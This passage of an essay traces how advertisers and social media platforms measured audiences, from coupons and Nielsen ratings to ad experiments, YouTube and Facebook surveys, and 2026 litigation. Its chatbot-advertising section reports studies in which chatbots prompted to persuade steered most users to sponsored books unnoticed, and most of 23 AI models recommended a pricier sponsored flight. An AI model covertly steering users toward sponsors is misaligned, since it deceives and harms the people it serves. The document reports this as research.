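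Some evidence still supports the view that the failures came first. Nobody turned Kuznets's 1937 list into well-known figures until pollution had made growth controversial. The alternative measures of 1972 and 1990 are also rough enough that a cautious official could have called them unfinished. If the Commerce Department's archives showed that its staff tried Kuznets's subtractions in the 1940s and could not get stable results, more of the delay would count as invention lag.

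Bhutan, New Zealand and several other countries already publish dashboards of welfare measures broader than GDP. Suppose one of them used its dashboard to decide budgets or promotions for ten years, and its people ended up no healthier or more satisfied than those of similar countries. That result would do the most to support the long refusal to replace GDP, especially if local officials had inflated the new figures as freely as they once inflated GDP in Tianjin.

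## Advertising: measures built for the advertiser

A company that misjudges its advertising loses its own money, so advertisers have had a stronger reason than governments to replace bad measures, and they have replaced several over the past century. But they wanted to know whether advertising increased sales, and nobody had the same reason to find out whether it was good for the people who saw it.

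### From coupons to viewable ads

Early mail-order firms printed a different code on the coupon in each advertisement and, at their own expense, counted the replies each one produced. The American copywriter Claude Hopkins argued in *Scientific Advertising* (1923) that an advertisement's only purpose was to make sales, and that these "keyed" coupons could turn advertising into an exact science. Counting replies was a good way to choose between two advertisements for the same product, but a worse guide to whether either was worth running, because people also sent in coupons when they only wanted the free sample or would have bought the product anyway.

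Brands that sold through shops often had no replies to count, so they relied on a magazine's circulation. Publishers exaggerated it until 1914, when advertisers, agencies and publishers set up a bureau to audit the figures. But an audited copy might still go unread. From about 1930, George Gallup and Daniel Starch sent interviewers to go through an issue with its readers and ask what they had noticed, and agencies and publishers bought the results. Some readers claimed to remember advertisements that had never appeared.

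Radio had no copies to audit, so in 1930 American advertisers backed a telephone survey of what people had heard the day before. This method favoured programmes that were easy to remember. A rival survey recorded what people were listening to when the phone rang. The research firm A. C. Nielsen later put meters on radio and television sets, though the meters couldn't detect whether anyone was in the room. Broadcasters, agencies and advertisers paid for ratings, and stations inflated them by saving their best programmes and prize contests for the weeks when Nielsen measured local audiences.

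On the web, a click at least showed that someone had responded. In 1996 Procter & Gamble persuaded Yahoo to charge it by the click. Site owners and advertisers' competitors then generated false clicks, and in 2006 Google agreed to a settlement of up to $90 million with advertisers who had paid for them. Genuine clicks could also mislead advertisers about how much an ad increased purchases. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, by Lewis, Rao and Reiley, compares clicks and other new online metrics with the true effects of advertising on purchases. In Lewis and Reiley's experiment with 1.6 million customers of a large retailer, online ads raised purchases by about 5%, but 78% of the increase came from people who never clicked.

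Companies that paid each time an ad loaded had a different problem. Many ads loaded where nobody could see them, such as at the foot of a long page. Trade bodies for advertisers, agencies and publishers sponsored a 2014 standard that counts a display ad as viewable if at least half of it is on screen for one second. Some sites responded with ads that stay in place while the reader scrolls.

In most of these cases, buyers paid for a new measure after learning that the old one had cost them money, as the failure-first view predicts. But none of these measures showed whether an ad changed what anyone bought. To find that out, an advertiser has to withhold ads from some people and compare their purchases with everyone else's. Russell Ackoff and James Emshoff did this for Budweiser in the early 1960s by varying its advertising across American markets, and found the brewer could spend much less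 without losing sales. Fifty years later, many large advertisers still didn't run such tests.

### Two attempts to measure the return

eBay was one of the largest buyers of search ads when it tested them in 2012. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, began with ads that appeared when people searched for the word "eBay". The company stopped buying these on Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN but kept them on Google. Clicks from MSN to eBay fell by 5.6%, according to Blake and colleagues' supplement. Much of this was seasonal, since clicks from Google fell over the same weeks. After they corrected for that, the loss was about half a percent. Nearly everyone who would have clicked on the ad had clicked on the free link below it.

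eBay then stopped its other Google search ads in a random 30% of American market areas for about two months. Sales there barely fell. Conventional estimates, which compared sales with spending, had implied a return of more than 1,600%, but the experiment put it at −63%, a loss of 63 cents on every dollar. The ads did attract new and occasional customers. Most of the money, however, went on frequent customers who would have bought anyway.

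eBay could learn this because it had an enormous number of customers. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao (2015) showed in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* how little most companies can learn. They analysed 25 online experiments with American retailers and brokerages, which together had spent $2.8 million on ads. As a World Bank blog post on an earlier draft notes, a typical experiment had more than a million customers. Even so, the median 95% confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide.

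Advertising returns are hard to measure because spending varies far more between customers than any ad can change it. In a typical case, a campaign costs 14 cents per customer, the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit, and the average customer spends $7 during the campaign. Many customers spend nothing and a few spend hundreds, so the standard deviation is $75. For a 25% return, the ads need to raise average spending by 35 cents, which is less than 0.005 standard deviations. If the retailer shows the ads to 500,000 customers and withholds them from another 500,000, its 95% confidence interval for the return will run from roughly −80% to +130%. To reliably distinguish a 25% return from zero, it would need about 36 million customers.

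These figures justify some of the delay in adopting experiments. Incentives probably explain some of it too. A marketing manager has little reason to run a test that could shrink the department's budget, and an agency or website that earns money from ads has even less.

An ad's effect on its audience's welfare is also hard to measure, because small effects take large samples to detect. Researchers needed thousands of participants to detect the effect of leaving Facebook, and the effect of one ad campaign is probably far smaller. They therefore have a realistic chance of detecting harm only from advertising as a whole, or from all the ads on a large platform.

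### Whether a sale shows a benefit

John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that economists can't treat a sale as evidence of benefit if the seller also created the want. He used the term "dependence effect" for the way production creates wants. If a woman didn't want a new car until she saw it advertised, buying it may only make her as satisfied as she was before she saw the advertisement. A country that produces more wants along with more goods isn't necessarily better off, so Galbraith's argument also applies to judging welfare by national income.

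Hayek replied in 1961 that this doesn't follow. Few wants beyond food, shelter and sex are innate, and nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature worthless. He also denied that any single producer could determine what people want, because each is only one influence among many.

Hayek was right that the origin of a want doesn't settle whether it is worth satisfying. But he argues from examples of wants that people have good reason to be glad of, and sales figures don't show which wants are of that kind.

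In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy analysed advertising without assuming that ads change people's tastes. They treated an ad as something people consume, which they may like or dislike, and which makes the advertised product worth more to them. Broadcasters have to compensate viewers for ads they dislike, usually with free programmes.

On this account an ad can raise sales and lower welfare. Suppose a pair of trainers would add 3 points to a teenager's welfare, but paying for them would take away 5, so she doesn't buy them and stays at 0. Then an ad makes her ashamed of her old shoes, which lowers her to −6. The new trainers would bring her up to 1, a gain of 7, so she pays the 5 and ends up at −4. An economist would record a consumer surplus of 2, although she would have been better off if she had never seen the ad. If the ad had instead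 told her about a useful feature that made the trainers worth 7 to her, she would have ended up at 2, and the seller would have recorded the same sale.

### What researchers have measured in audiences

In *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019) compared national advertising spending with surveys of roughly a million people in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011, who rated their life satisfaction on a four-step scale. Increases in advertising tended to precede declines in satisfaction, even after adjusting for personal circumstances, lasting differences between countries and the business cycle. A doubling of spending was associated with a fall in satisfaction of about 3%. The researchers accept that ads also help people choose better products, so this would be the net effect.

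The study is weaker than its million responses make it look, because each country has only one advertising figure a year, at most 864 in total. Nobody assigned the spending at random, and companies advertise more when they expect people to buy more, so something else that changed in those years could have made people less satisfied. The data also end before most advertising moved online.

Google came closer to making the audience's experience count in its decisions. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied "ads blindness", their term for how people learn to ignore search ads. They showed one random group more ads than another for a long period, then showed both groups identical pages. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked reflected what they had learned.

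Ad revenue depends on the number of ads and how often people click each one. If Google showed 10% more ads, revenue would at first rise by about 10%. If users then learned to click each ad 12% less often, revenue would be about 3% lower than before, but a two-week experiment might miss the fall. Studies of this effect led Google to halve the number of search ads on mobile devices. By Google's own measures, user experience improved greatly, and the company expected long-run revenue to rise.

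Google had a reason to show fewer ads because annoyed users became less profitable, but that won't happen on every platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension. When the extension hid 82% of ads, people spent only 6% more time on the site. A platform that cut its ads that far would lose much more revenue than it gained from the extra time.

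Perhaps people don't mind the ads much. For years, Facebook had kept a small random group of users free of ads to measure the combined effect of its changes. Collis and his colleagues used this group to study welfare in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. They recruited 53,166 users, some with ads and some without, and used real payments to find out how much people would want to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The median was about $32, with no significant difference between the groups. The study would probably have detected a difference of around 10%.

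This is good evidence that ads do little to reduce how much users value Facebook. It doesn't address Galbraith's argument, because the teenager with the trainers could value Facebook as much as ever and still be worse off for what she saw there.

### Advertising in AI chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. By October the programme covered 89 countries, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. The ads appear below the answers, and a separate system selects them.

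Advertisers soon had sophisticated tools. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists ten firms that trace sales back to ads, and three that are helping OpenAI explore regional experiments like eBay's. Cruder figures are still common. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) compares revenue per visit, which doesn't show how many visitors would have bought anyway.

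Much less is public about the effect on users. In January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and would put users' trust ahead of revenue. In March, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of dismissing ads in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), without defining the metrics or giving figures. Low dismissal rates may mean that people find the ads useful, or that they have learned to ignore them. In an Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults, 63% expected ads to reduce their trust in AI search results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. Both findings could be right, since people often object to ads in advance and then tolerate them.

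A company could also influence the answer itself, and measures of trust and satisfaction might not reveal a problem. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book. They had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, but most participants didn't know this.

| How participants searched | Chose a sponsored book |
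|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |

Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot without a warning noticed any bias. Chatbot users were more satisfied than search engine users and about as likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

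These participants may have lost little, as someone who trusts people's choices could argue. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the others, whereas real sponsors might pay most to promote products that are expensive or hard to sell on their merits. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 AI models, when gently prompted by their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

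The main chatbot companies don't say they sell this kind of influence, and the second row of the table is closer to what they offer. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, propose to measure commercial influence by how much it changes the probability that a product is recommended or chosen. An outsider can't observe what the probability would be without the influence, because only the company can run the same model without it. Qiu and Mei add that there is still no framework for measuring subtler effects, such as a gradual change in what someone wants.

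Some researchers have started asking readers to judge responses that contain ads. *LLMAdBench* (2026) has people compare two such responses and say which is more helpful, which seems less manipulative and which ad they would be more likely to click. These separate questions distinguish what the advertiser wants from what the reader wants, though readers can't report manipulation they haven't noticed.

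### Separate dates for advertisers and audiences

Advertisers count readers, viewers or responses as a proxy for extra sales. Those sales are in turn used as a proxy for any benefit to the people who see the ads.

| Event | Advertiser | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy comes under pressure | By 1914: publishers inflate circulation | By 1923: advertisers select ads by the sales they trace |
| Someone states the gap | By 1923: Hopkins | By 1958: Galbraith |
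| Someone devises a usable alternative | Early 1960s: Budweiser's market tests | 2024: the study of Facebook's ad-free group, for one platform |
| Someone collects it routinely | 2010s: large platforms offer controlled tests | Not yet |
| It governs decisions | In part, as at eBay from 2012 | Not yet, though Google's cut in mobile ads came close |

Advertisers waited about 50 years for a usable test of advertising's effect on sales, then took another 50 to adopt it even in part. For audiences, the invention lag is about a century, and ignorance doesn't explain most of it. By the early 1970s, researchers had controlled tests of advertising, surveys of life satisfaction and the payment scheme that economists later used to value Facebook. The companies that could have paid to combine these had no use for the answer. An invention lag, like an adoption lag, can therefore occur because nobody with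 the money wants the better measure.

A cable company in the 1970s could have removed the ads from a random set of homes for a year and asked the families how they were. This makes it less convincing to argue that the effects of advertising as a whole were too small to measure until platforms could experiment on millions of people, though that argument is plausible for a single campaign.

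## Recommender systems: from clicks to watch time to surveys

Social media companies can easily run the kind of experiment the cable company never ran. They change what a random group of users sees and can compare that group with everyone else within weeks. They can also survey millions of people at little cost. This industry should therefore have been the most likely to find better measures of welfare and adopt them quickly.

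### How a platform ranks a feed

A recommender system is a program that picks items to show each user. It usually removes clearly illegal material, selects candidate posts, ranks them and places ads between them, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains. The company that runs it wants to keep people entertained so that they see more ads, but that aim is too broad to determine which of two posts to show first. Engineers therefore rank posts by things a program can predict.

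For each post, the program estimates how likely the user is to take various actions, such as liking or replying to it. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen and adds up the results. X (formerly Twitter) has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

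Suppose a program has to choose between showing a user a friend's photo of a new puppy and a stranger's insult to the party she votes for. It gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27. It can also predict whether she would say in a survey that a post was worth her time.

| | Puppy photo | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a reply | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Score from likes and replies | 0.47 | 0.86 |
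| Chance she would call it worth her time | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score with a survey weight of 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Score with a survey weight of 2 | 1.87 | 1.46 |

If only likes and replies count, the insult ranks first because she might reply in anger. A survey weight of 2 puts the puppy first. A weight of 0.5 changes both scores but leaves the insult first, because the order reverses only when the weight exceeds about 0.98. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys in its ranking even if they hardly affect what anyone sees.

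Ranking by engagement works well for platform companies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop for 18 experts from seven large platforms and several research institutions. It cites a 2020 experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed. Over three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. But the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook, probably because its usual ranking also scores posts for quality. So abandoning ranking would not clearly help users either.

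### YouTube's three measures

When YouTube began building its recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone much the same ones. It then personalized its suggestions but still chose them largely by clicks. YouTube's 2012 announcement *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared this to recommending a television programme because many people had flicked past it while channel surfing.

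YouTube later reported that views fell by 20% as soon as it added watch time to its ranking. But total viewing time rose immediately, and YouTube took this as a sign that viewers were happier. Creators soon tried to exploit the new measure. Some shortened their videos so that more viewers would finish them, and others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this wouldn't work, because it favoured videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session. That made padding less useful, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves, videos that leave the impulsive self wanting more also lengthen sessions.

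Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, noticed another problem after watching a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. He thought it was very good, but YouTube had no data on how much he had liked it. He also worried, Arab News reported in 2017, that many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights and make-up tutorials were a waste. YouTube began surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked whether a video they had watched in the past week was "one of the best", "one of the worst" or something in between.

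Sources disagree about when survey answers began to affect recommendations. Arab News dates the change to January 2017, but *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) cites a YouTube spokeswoman who said the company changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". They may be describing different stages of the same change. Either way, the change came four or five years after the switch to watch time.

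In a later version, viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and YouTube counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has to predict everyone else's. It checks the predictions against answers it left out of the training. An hour of three-star videos adds nothing to valued watchtime, though it may bring in as much advertising revenue as an hour of five-star videos.

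Ratings have their own flaws. Someone who believes that the moon landing was a hoax may give five stars to a video promoting that claim, and YouTube's executives admitted that their system would then recommend it more widely. Fans give high ratings to celebrities they already follow, and angry viewers sometimes organize to mark a video down. A hedonist might accept the hoax believer's five stars, but an objective-list theorist who values knowledge would not. YouTube sided with the objective-list theorist for news and science, where it pays people to judge how accurate and authoritative videos are and lets their judgements override viewers' satisfaction.

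The surveys also didn't replace the company's main goal, which in 2017 was still to maximize viewing time. In 2019, YouTube had an internal measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it worked, Bergen and Shaw reported. This mattered because YouTube used such measures to decide how to pay staff and design its software.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook began asking users for ratings at least as early as YouTube did. From 2014 it paid a panel of people to rate the posts in their own feeds and explain their answers. In February 2016 it announced that it would rank posts by how likely a person was to want them at the top of their feed, as well as how likely the person was to like, click, comment on or share them. Facebook started the panel after clickbait had become a common nuisance, so the panel followed a failure, though a fairly mild one.

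In 2018 Facebook made "meaningful social interactions" its main objective. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, describes the measure as essentially likes, comments and shares among friends and family, though the name suggests something close to welfare. If an uncle and niece trade insults under a video he shared, each comment counts as a meaningful interaction. The former Facebook employee who wrote Surge AI's description recalls that the experiments that raised the measure most also tended to promote the most low-quality content.

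Surge AI has a commercial reason to criticize engagement measures, but Facebook's internal documents support the criticism. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by Facebook's own scoring. In 2020 the company found that its most widely seen posts were less likely than average to be called "good for the world" by users. In 2021 it stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares.

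Facebook had also tested whether the 2018 change made people better off. It kept the old ranking for a random group of users and compared them with the rest. With the new ranking, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing after six months.

That survey was large enough that, if half of the 100,000 had the new ranking, Facebook would probably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. This is about a third of the improvement in emotional state that people later reported after leaving Facebook for six weeks. So the new ranking probably had little direct effect on its users' wellbeing. The test couldn't measure indirect effects. For example, if publishers wrote angrier posts because these now did better, the posts would also reach people who still had the old ranking. Both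 rankings were also based mainly on engagement, so the test doesn't show what a ranking designed for wellbeing would do.

### Four levels at which a metric can act

A company that says it "uses" a survey might mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective.

| Level | What it decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | What a team or the whole company aims for | Daily users, revenue |
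| Holdback | Whether 6 to 12 months of changes worked, compared with users who didn't get them | Change in daily users or views |
| Launch | Whether to release a feature after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function | Which post comes first | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

The survey term in the puppy example works at the lowest level. Suppose an engineer proposes to raise its weight from 0.5 to 2, and a test shows that people like their feeds better but visit slightly less often. If the company judges launches by the number of visits, it will reject the change. It can keep surveying people for years without their answers ever changing such a decision.

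A survey could also determine how a platform ranks content without being part of the ranking formula. If the topline goal were satisfaction as measured by the survey, engineers would look for the weights on likes, replies and watch time that raised it. An outsider can therefore learn more about what a company is optimizing for from its topline and launch objectives than from a list of its ranking signals.

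Surveys are noisy, which is an innocent reason to keep them at the lower levels. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used programs to predict answers to item surveys, which ask about a single post or video. One said that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. Surveys about a platform as a whole are even harder to use, because a single change to the ranking rarely affects the answers much. To reliably detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, a company needs about 157,000 answers from each group in an experiment, whereas it can count everybody's clicks. Measures of users' sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions," according to an internal Facebook document from 2020.

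This excuse is more convincing for a small platform than for one with billions of users. It is also more convincing for a two-week test than for an annual review, because the combined effect of a year's changes should be larger.

Companies also choose how to word the questions. "Was this worth your time?" is easy to say yes to, so its answers don't distinguish a good post from an excellent one. Several platforms tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers matched their existing quality scores, and former Facebook employees have said that this was why the company chose "good for the world". This is a reasonable way to check a survey, but a company can also use it to find an innocuous question that justifies a decision it has already made.

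### A survey that raised engagement

In January 2026 Meta described a survey for Reels, Facebook's short videos. It asks randomly chosen viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the viewers' answers, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had classed as matching their true interests did so.

Meta trained a program to predict the answers, which raised that figure to 63.2%, and added the prediction to its ranking formula. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

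This is good evidence that asking people can improve a recommender. But Meta trained its program to predict answers to one question, so better answers to it don't show that people were better off in other ways. A teenager with an eating disorder might truthfully say that a diet video matches her interests very well. Meta also judged each use of the program by whether it increased retention, meaning how many people keep coming back. Satisfaction and retention rose together, so the test doesn't show which Meta would have chosen if they had conflicted.

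That choice could matter a great deal even if the conflict were small. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform where most users prefer popular items but a few would love niche ones. If those few are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items to anyone. It could instead show each new user one popular and one niche item until it learned which they preferred. For a platform that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, this would lower engagement by 0.12% and raise users' total benefit by about 53%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a company that refused to lose any engagement would reject this approach.

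### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outsiders can check a ranking by asking users about it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this for Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 recruited users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

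The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents. Yet when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, though they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Selecting tweets for engagement therefore did little to give users what they said they wanted, and for political tweets it did worse than chronological order.

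Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's own answers. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Tweets hostile to the user's opponents were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets to choose from, so they may have had few civil ones from the other side to offer. Still, people who get the feed they ask for may hear mostly from those who agree with them.

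Epstein and colleagues studied 715 X users in the autumn of 2024 and compared the values they said they held, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed values they cared less about, with a correlation of −0.15. People's likes and reposts matched their values much better than their replies did. Since X gives replies a lot of weight, someone who argues with posts she dislikes may be training the algorithm to show her more of them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly. In a second sample, the mismatch appeared for Democrats but not for Republicans.

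Twitter had tried another approach some years earlier. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) assumed that people don't value the tweets they mark "See less often", and used this to work out how strongly every other action suggests that someone values a tweet. Retweets were stronger evidence than replies, and replies were stronger than clicks. The researchers applied the method to millions of Twitter users but chose not to judge it by engagement, since they were trying to measure value. In April 2023 Twitter still ranked tweets by ten kinds of predicted engagement.

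### Changing the feed for six months

These studies measure people's opinions of individual posts, not the effects of a different feed over time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 Americans over six months around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension rearranged, replaced or added posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. Others inserted reliable news, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable.

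Compared with the ordinary feeds, the five rankings together had these average effects.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of recent experiences on social media | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Wellbeing | No significant effect |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
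| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The reduction in hostility is small, though it would reverse about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. It could be partly luck, because Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still have been about a 40% chance of at least one result this strong. An earlier experiment on X found a similar reduction, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The effect might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, since the extension didn't work on phones and gave creators no reason to write differently.

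The increase in time spent on X also suggests that the company hadn't found the ranking that kept people there longest. If so, a platform may be able to make some improvements without reducing the time people spend on it, and may not have looked for them.

Users reported more bad experiences with the new feeds, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Adding news was also among the best ways to reduce hostility. A feed can therefore be better for a country's politics but less pleasant for the person reading it. A measure of welfare should count only the effect on the reader, but many proposals for better feeds are about the effect on politics.

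Removing unpleasant posts doesn't reliably help the reader either. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid toxic posts and comments from a random group of users for six weeks. The group's symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and they became lonelier. Hiding the same share of posts at random had no such effect. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users, perhaps because even toxic posts let them follow what people they knew were talking about.

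The study had only 664 participants, and its effect is surprisingly large compared with the small benefit other researchers have found from leaving Facebook. The study should be replicated before anyone redesigns a feed around it. But it gives a reason not to treat low toxicity as a measure of welfare just because toxicity sounds harmful.

### What the 2026 trials revealed

In 2026, several American courts heard claims that social media companies had harmed children. The evidence included internal documents about what the companies measured. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed apps that harmed young people, and awarded $6 million to a young woman and her mother, according to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

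The documents show that Meta tracked young people's use closely and set targets for it. In emails from 2014 and 2015, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, aimed to increase time spent by double-digit percentages, as Island Times reported. In a 2016 email, Instagram's overall goal was "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. According to a 2020 document, 11-year-olds, who are too young to have an account, were four times as likely as older users to keep returning to Facebook. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes the exchange in court about this document.

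Zuckerberg said in a deposition that Meta had focused on metrics other than time spent since about 2017, according to Fortune (2026). A 2022 document, however, listed "milestones" under which average daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The head of Instagram had also written that his "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent, according to KQ2. The document shows that executives were still tracking overall time spent, but it doesn't prove Zuckerberg wrong, because a milestone can be a forecast instead of a target.

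Zuckerberg's defence was a version of revealed preference. He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable (Daily Journal, 2026) and said it was a "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable to them (Education Week, 2026). By then his company had years of evidence against relying on that assumption. In 2018 he himself had written that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

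Instagram's research on "like" counts shows that users' choices may reveal little about what they want. Hiding the counts reduced unfavourable comparisons with other people by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing. Only 0.72% of users hid the counts when they had to turn the feature on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Cunningham and colleagues take these last two figures from a Meta document that Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit. Someone judging by users' choices would conclude that almost nobody wanted the counts hidden or that about a third did, depending on the default.

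Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Meta also agreed to set a hard cap on children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, send no notifications during weekday school hours, and limit features such as like counts. For children, time spent had been something to maximize, and the settlement now restricts it.

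Less time is also only a proxy for welfare, because half an hour of bullying is worse than an hour of piano lessons. Fortune (2026) later reported that jurors in the same trial saw a statement in a Meta document that the company sometimes complies with regulators "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Instagram's director of product design said he didn't remember whether he had written it. A company with that attitude could respect the cap and still make the permitted minutes as compelling as it liked.

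### Whether surveys came late or went unused

YouTube's history seems to fit the view that a proxy must fail before it is replaced. YouTube adopted watch time after problems with misleading thumbnails, and surveys after complaints about wasted evenings. But surveys also posed a technical problem. YouTube dropped its five-star ratings in 2010 because nearly everyone who rated a video gave it five stars. To get useful answers, it had to survey a random sample of viewers and predict what everyone else would have said, and its prediction software wasn't mature until about 2016.

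But the basic idea was much older. In 1994, readers rated online news articles from 1 to 5 in a research system called GroupLens, which used the ratings to predict which other articles they would like. Pollsters had already been questioning random samples of people for decades. A video platform could have combined the two methods before it ranked by watch time, though its early predictions would have been worse.

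The dates depend on whether the goal is to show people items they value or to make their lives go better.

| Event | Valuing an item | Users' wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy comes under pressure | By 2011: creators mislabel videos to win clicks | 2012: YouTube ranks by watch time |
| Someone states the gap | 2011: YouTube finds that clicks mislead | By 2017: a YouTube engineer worries that viewers feel their time was wasted |
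| Someone devises a usable alternative | 1994: GroupLens predicts readers' ratings | 2018: Facebook compares wellbeing under two rankings |
| Someone collects it routinely | 2014: Facebook's panel | In part, by 2020: Meta regularly asks about bad experiences |
| It governs decisions | In part, from 2016 | Not yet |

The first column shows no invention lag, and platforms began to use the alternative about five years after the trouble with clicks became clear. That was much faster than adoption in national income or advertising. The second column shows an invention lag of six years and an adoption lag of eight years so far. Even the invention lag may reflect priorities more than ignorance, because surveys of life satisfaction and online experiments both existed before 2012.

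Retention is the most likely reason the two columns differ. Item surveys can help a company keep its users, as several platforms told the workshop and Meta later reported, while wellbeing surveys offer no such benefit. But the evidence that companies adopt surveys only when they help retention is weaker than it looks, since companies have more reason to publish tests in which everyone gains. Facebook also went ahead with the changes to its video product that reduced time on the site, though its managers may have expected them to benefit the company later.

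Users' long-run choices seem to correct some of the mistakes of their short-run ones, which partly supports people who trust choices as evidence of what is good for users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks but had recovered and begun to rise by the third month. Facebook removed some of its quality scores for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. A platform that wanted to serve its users could therefore do much better just by waiting longer before judging a test.

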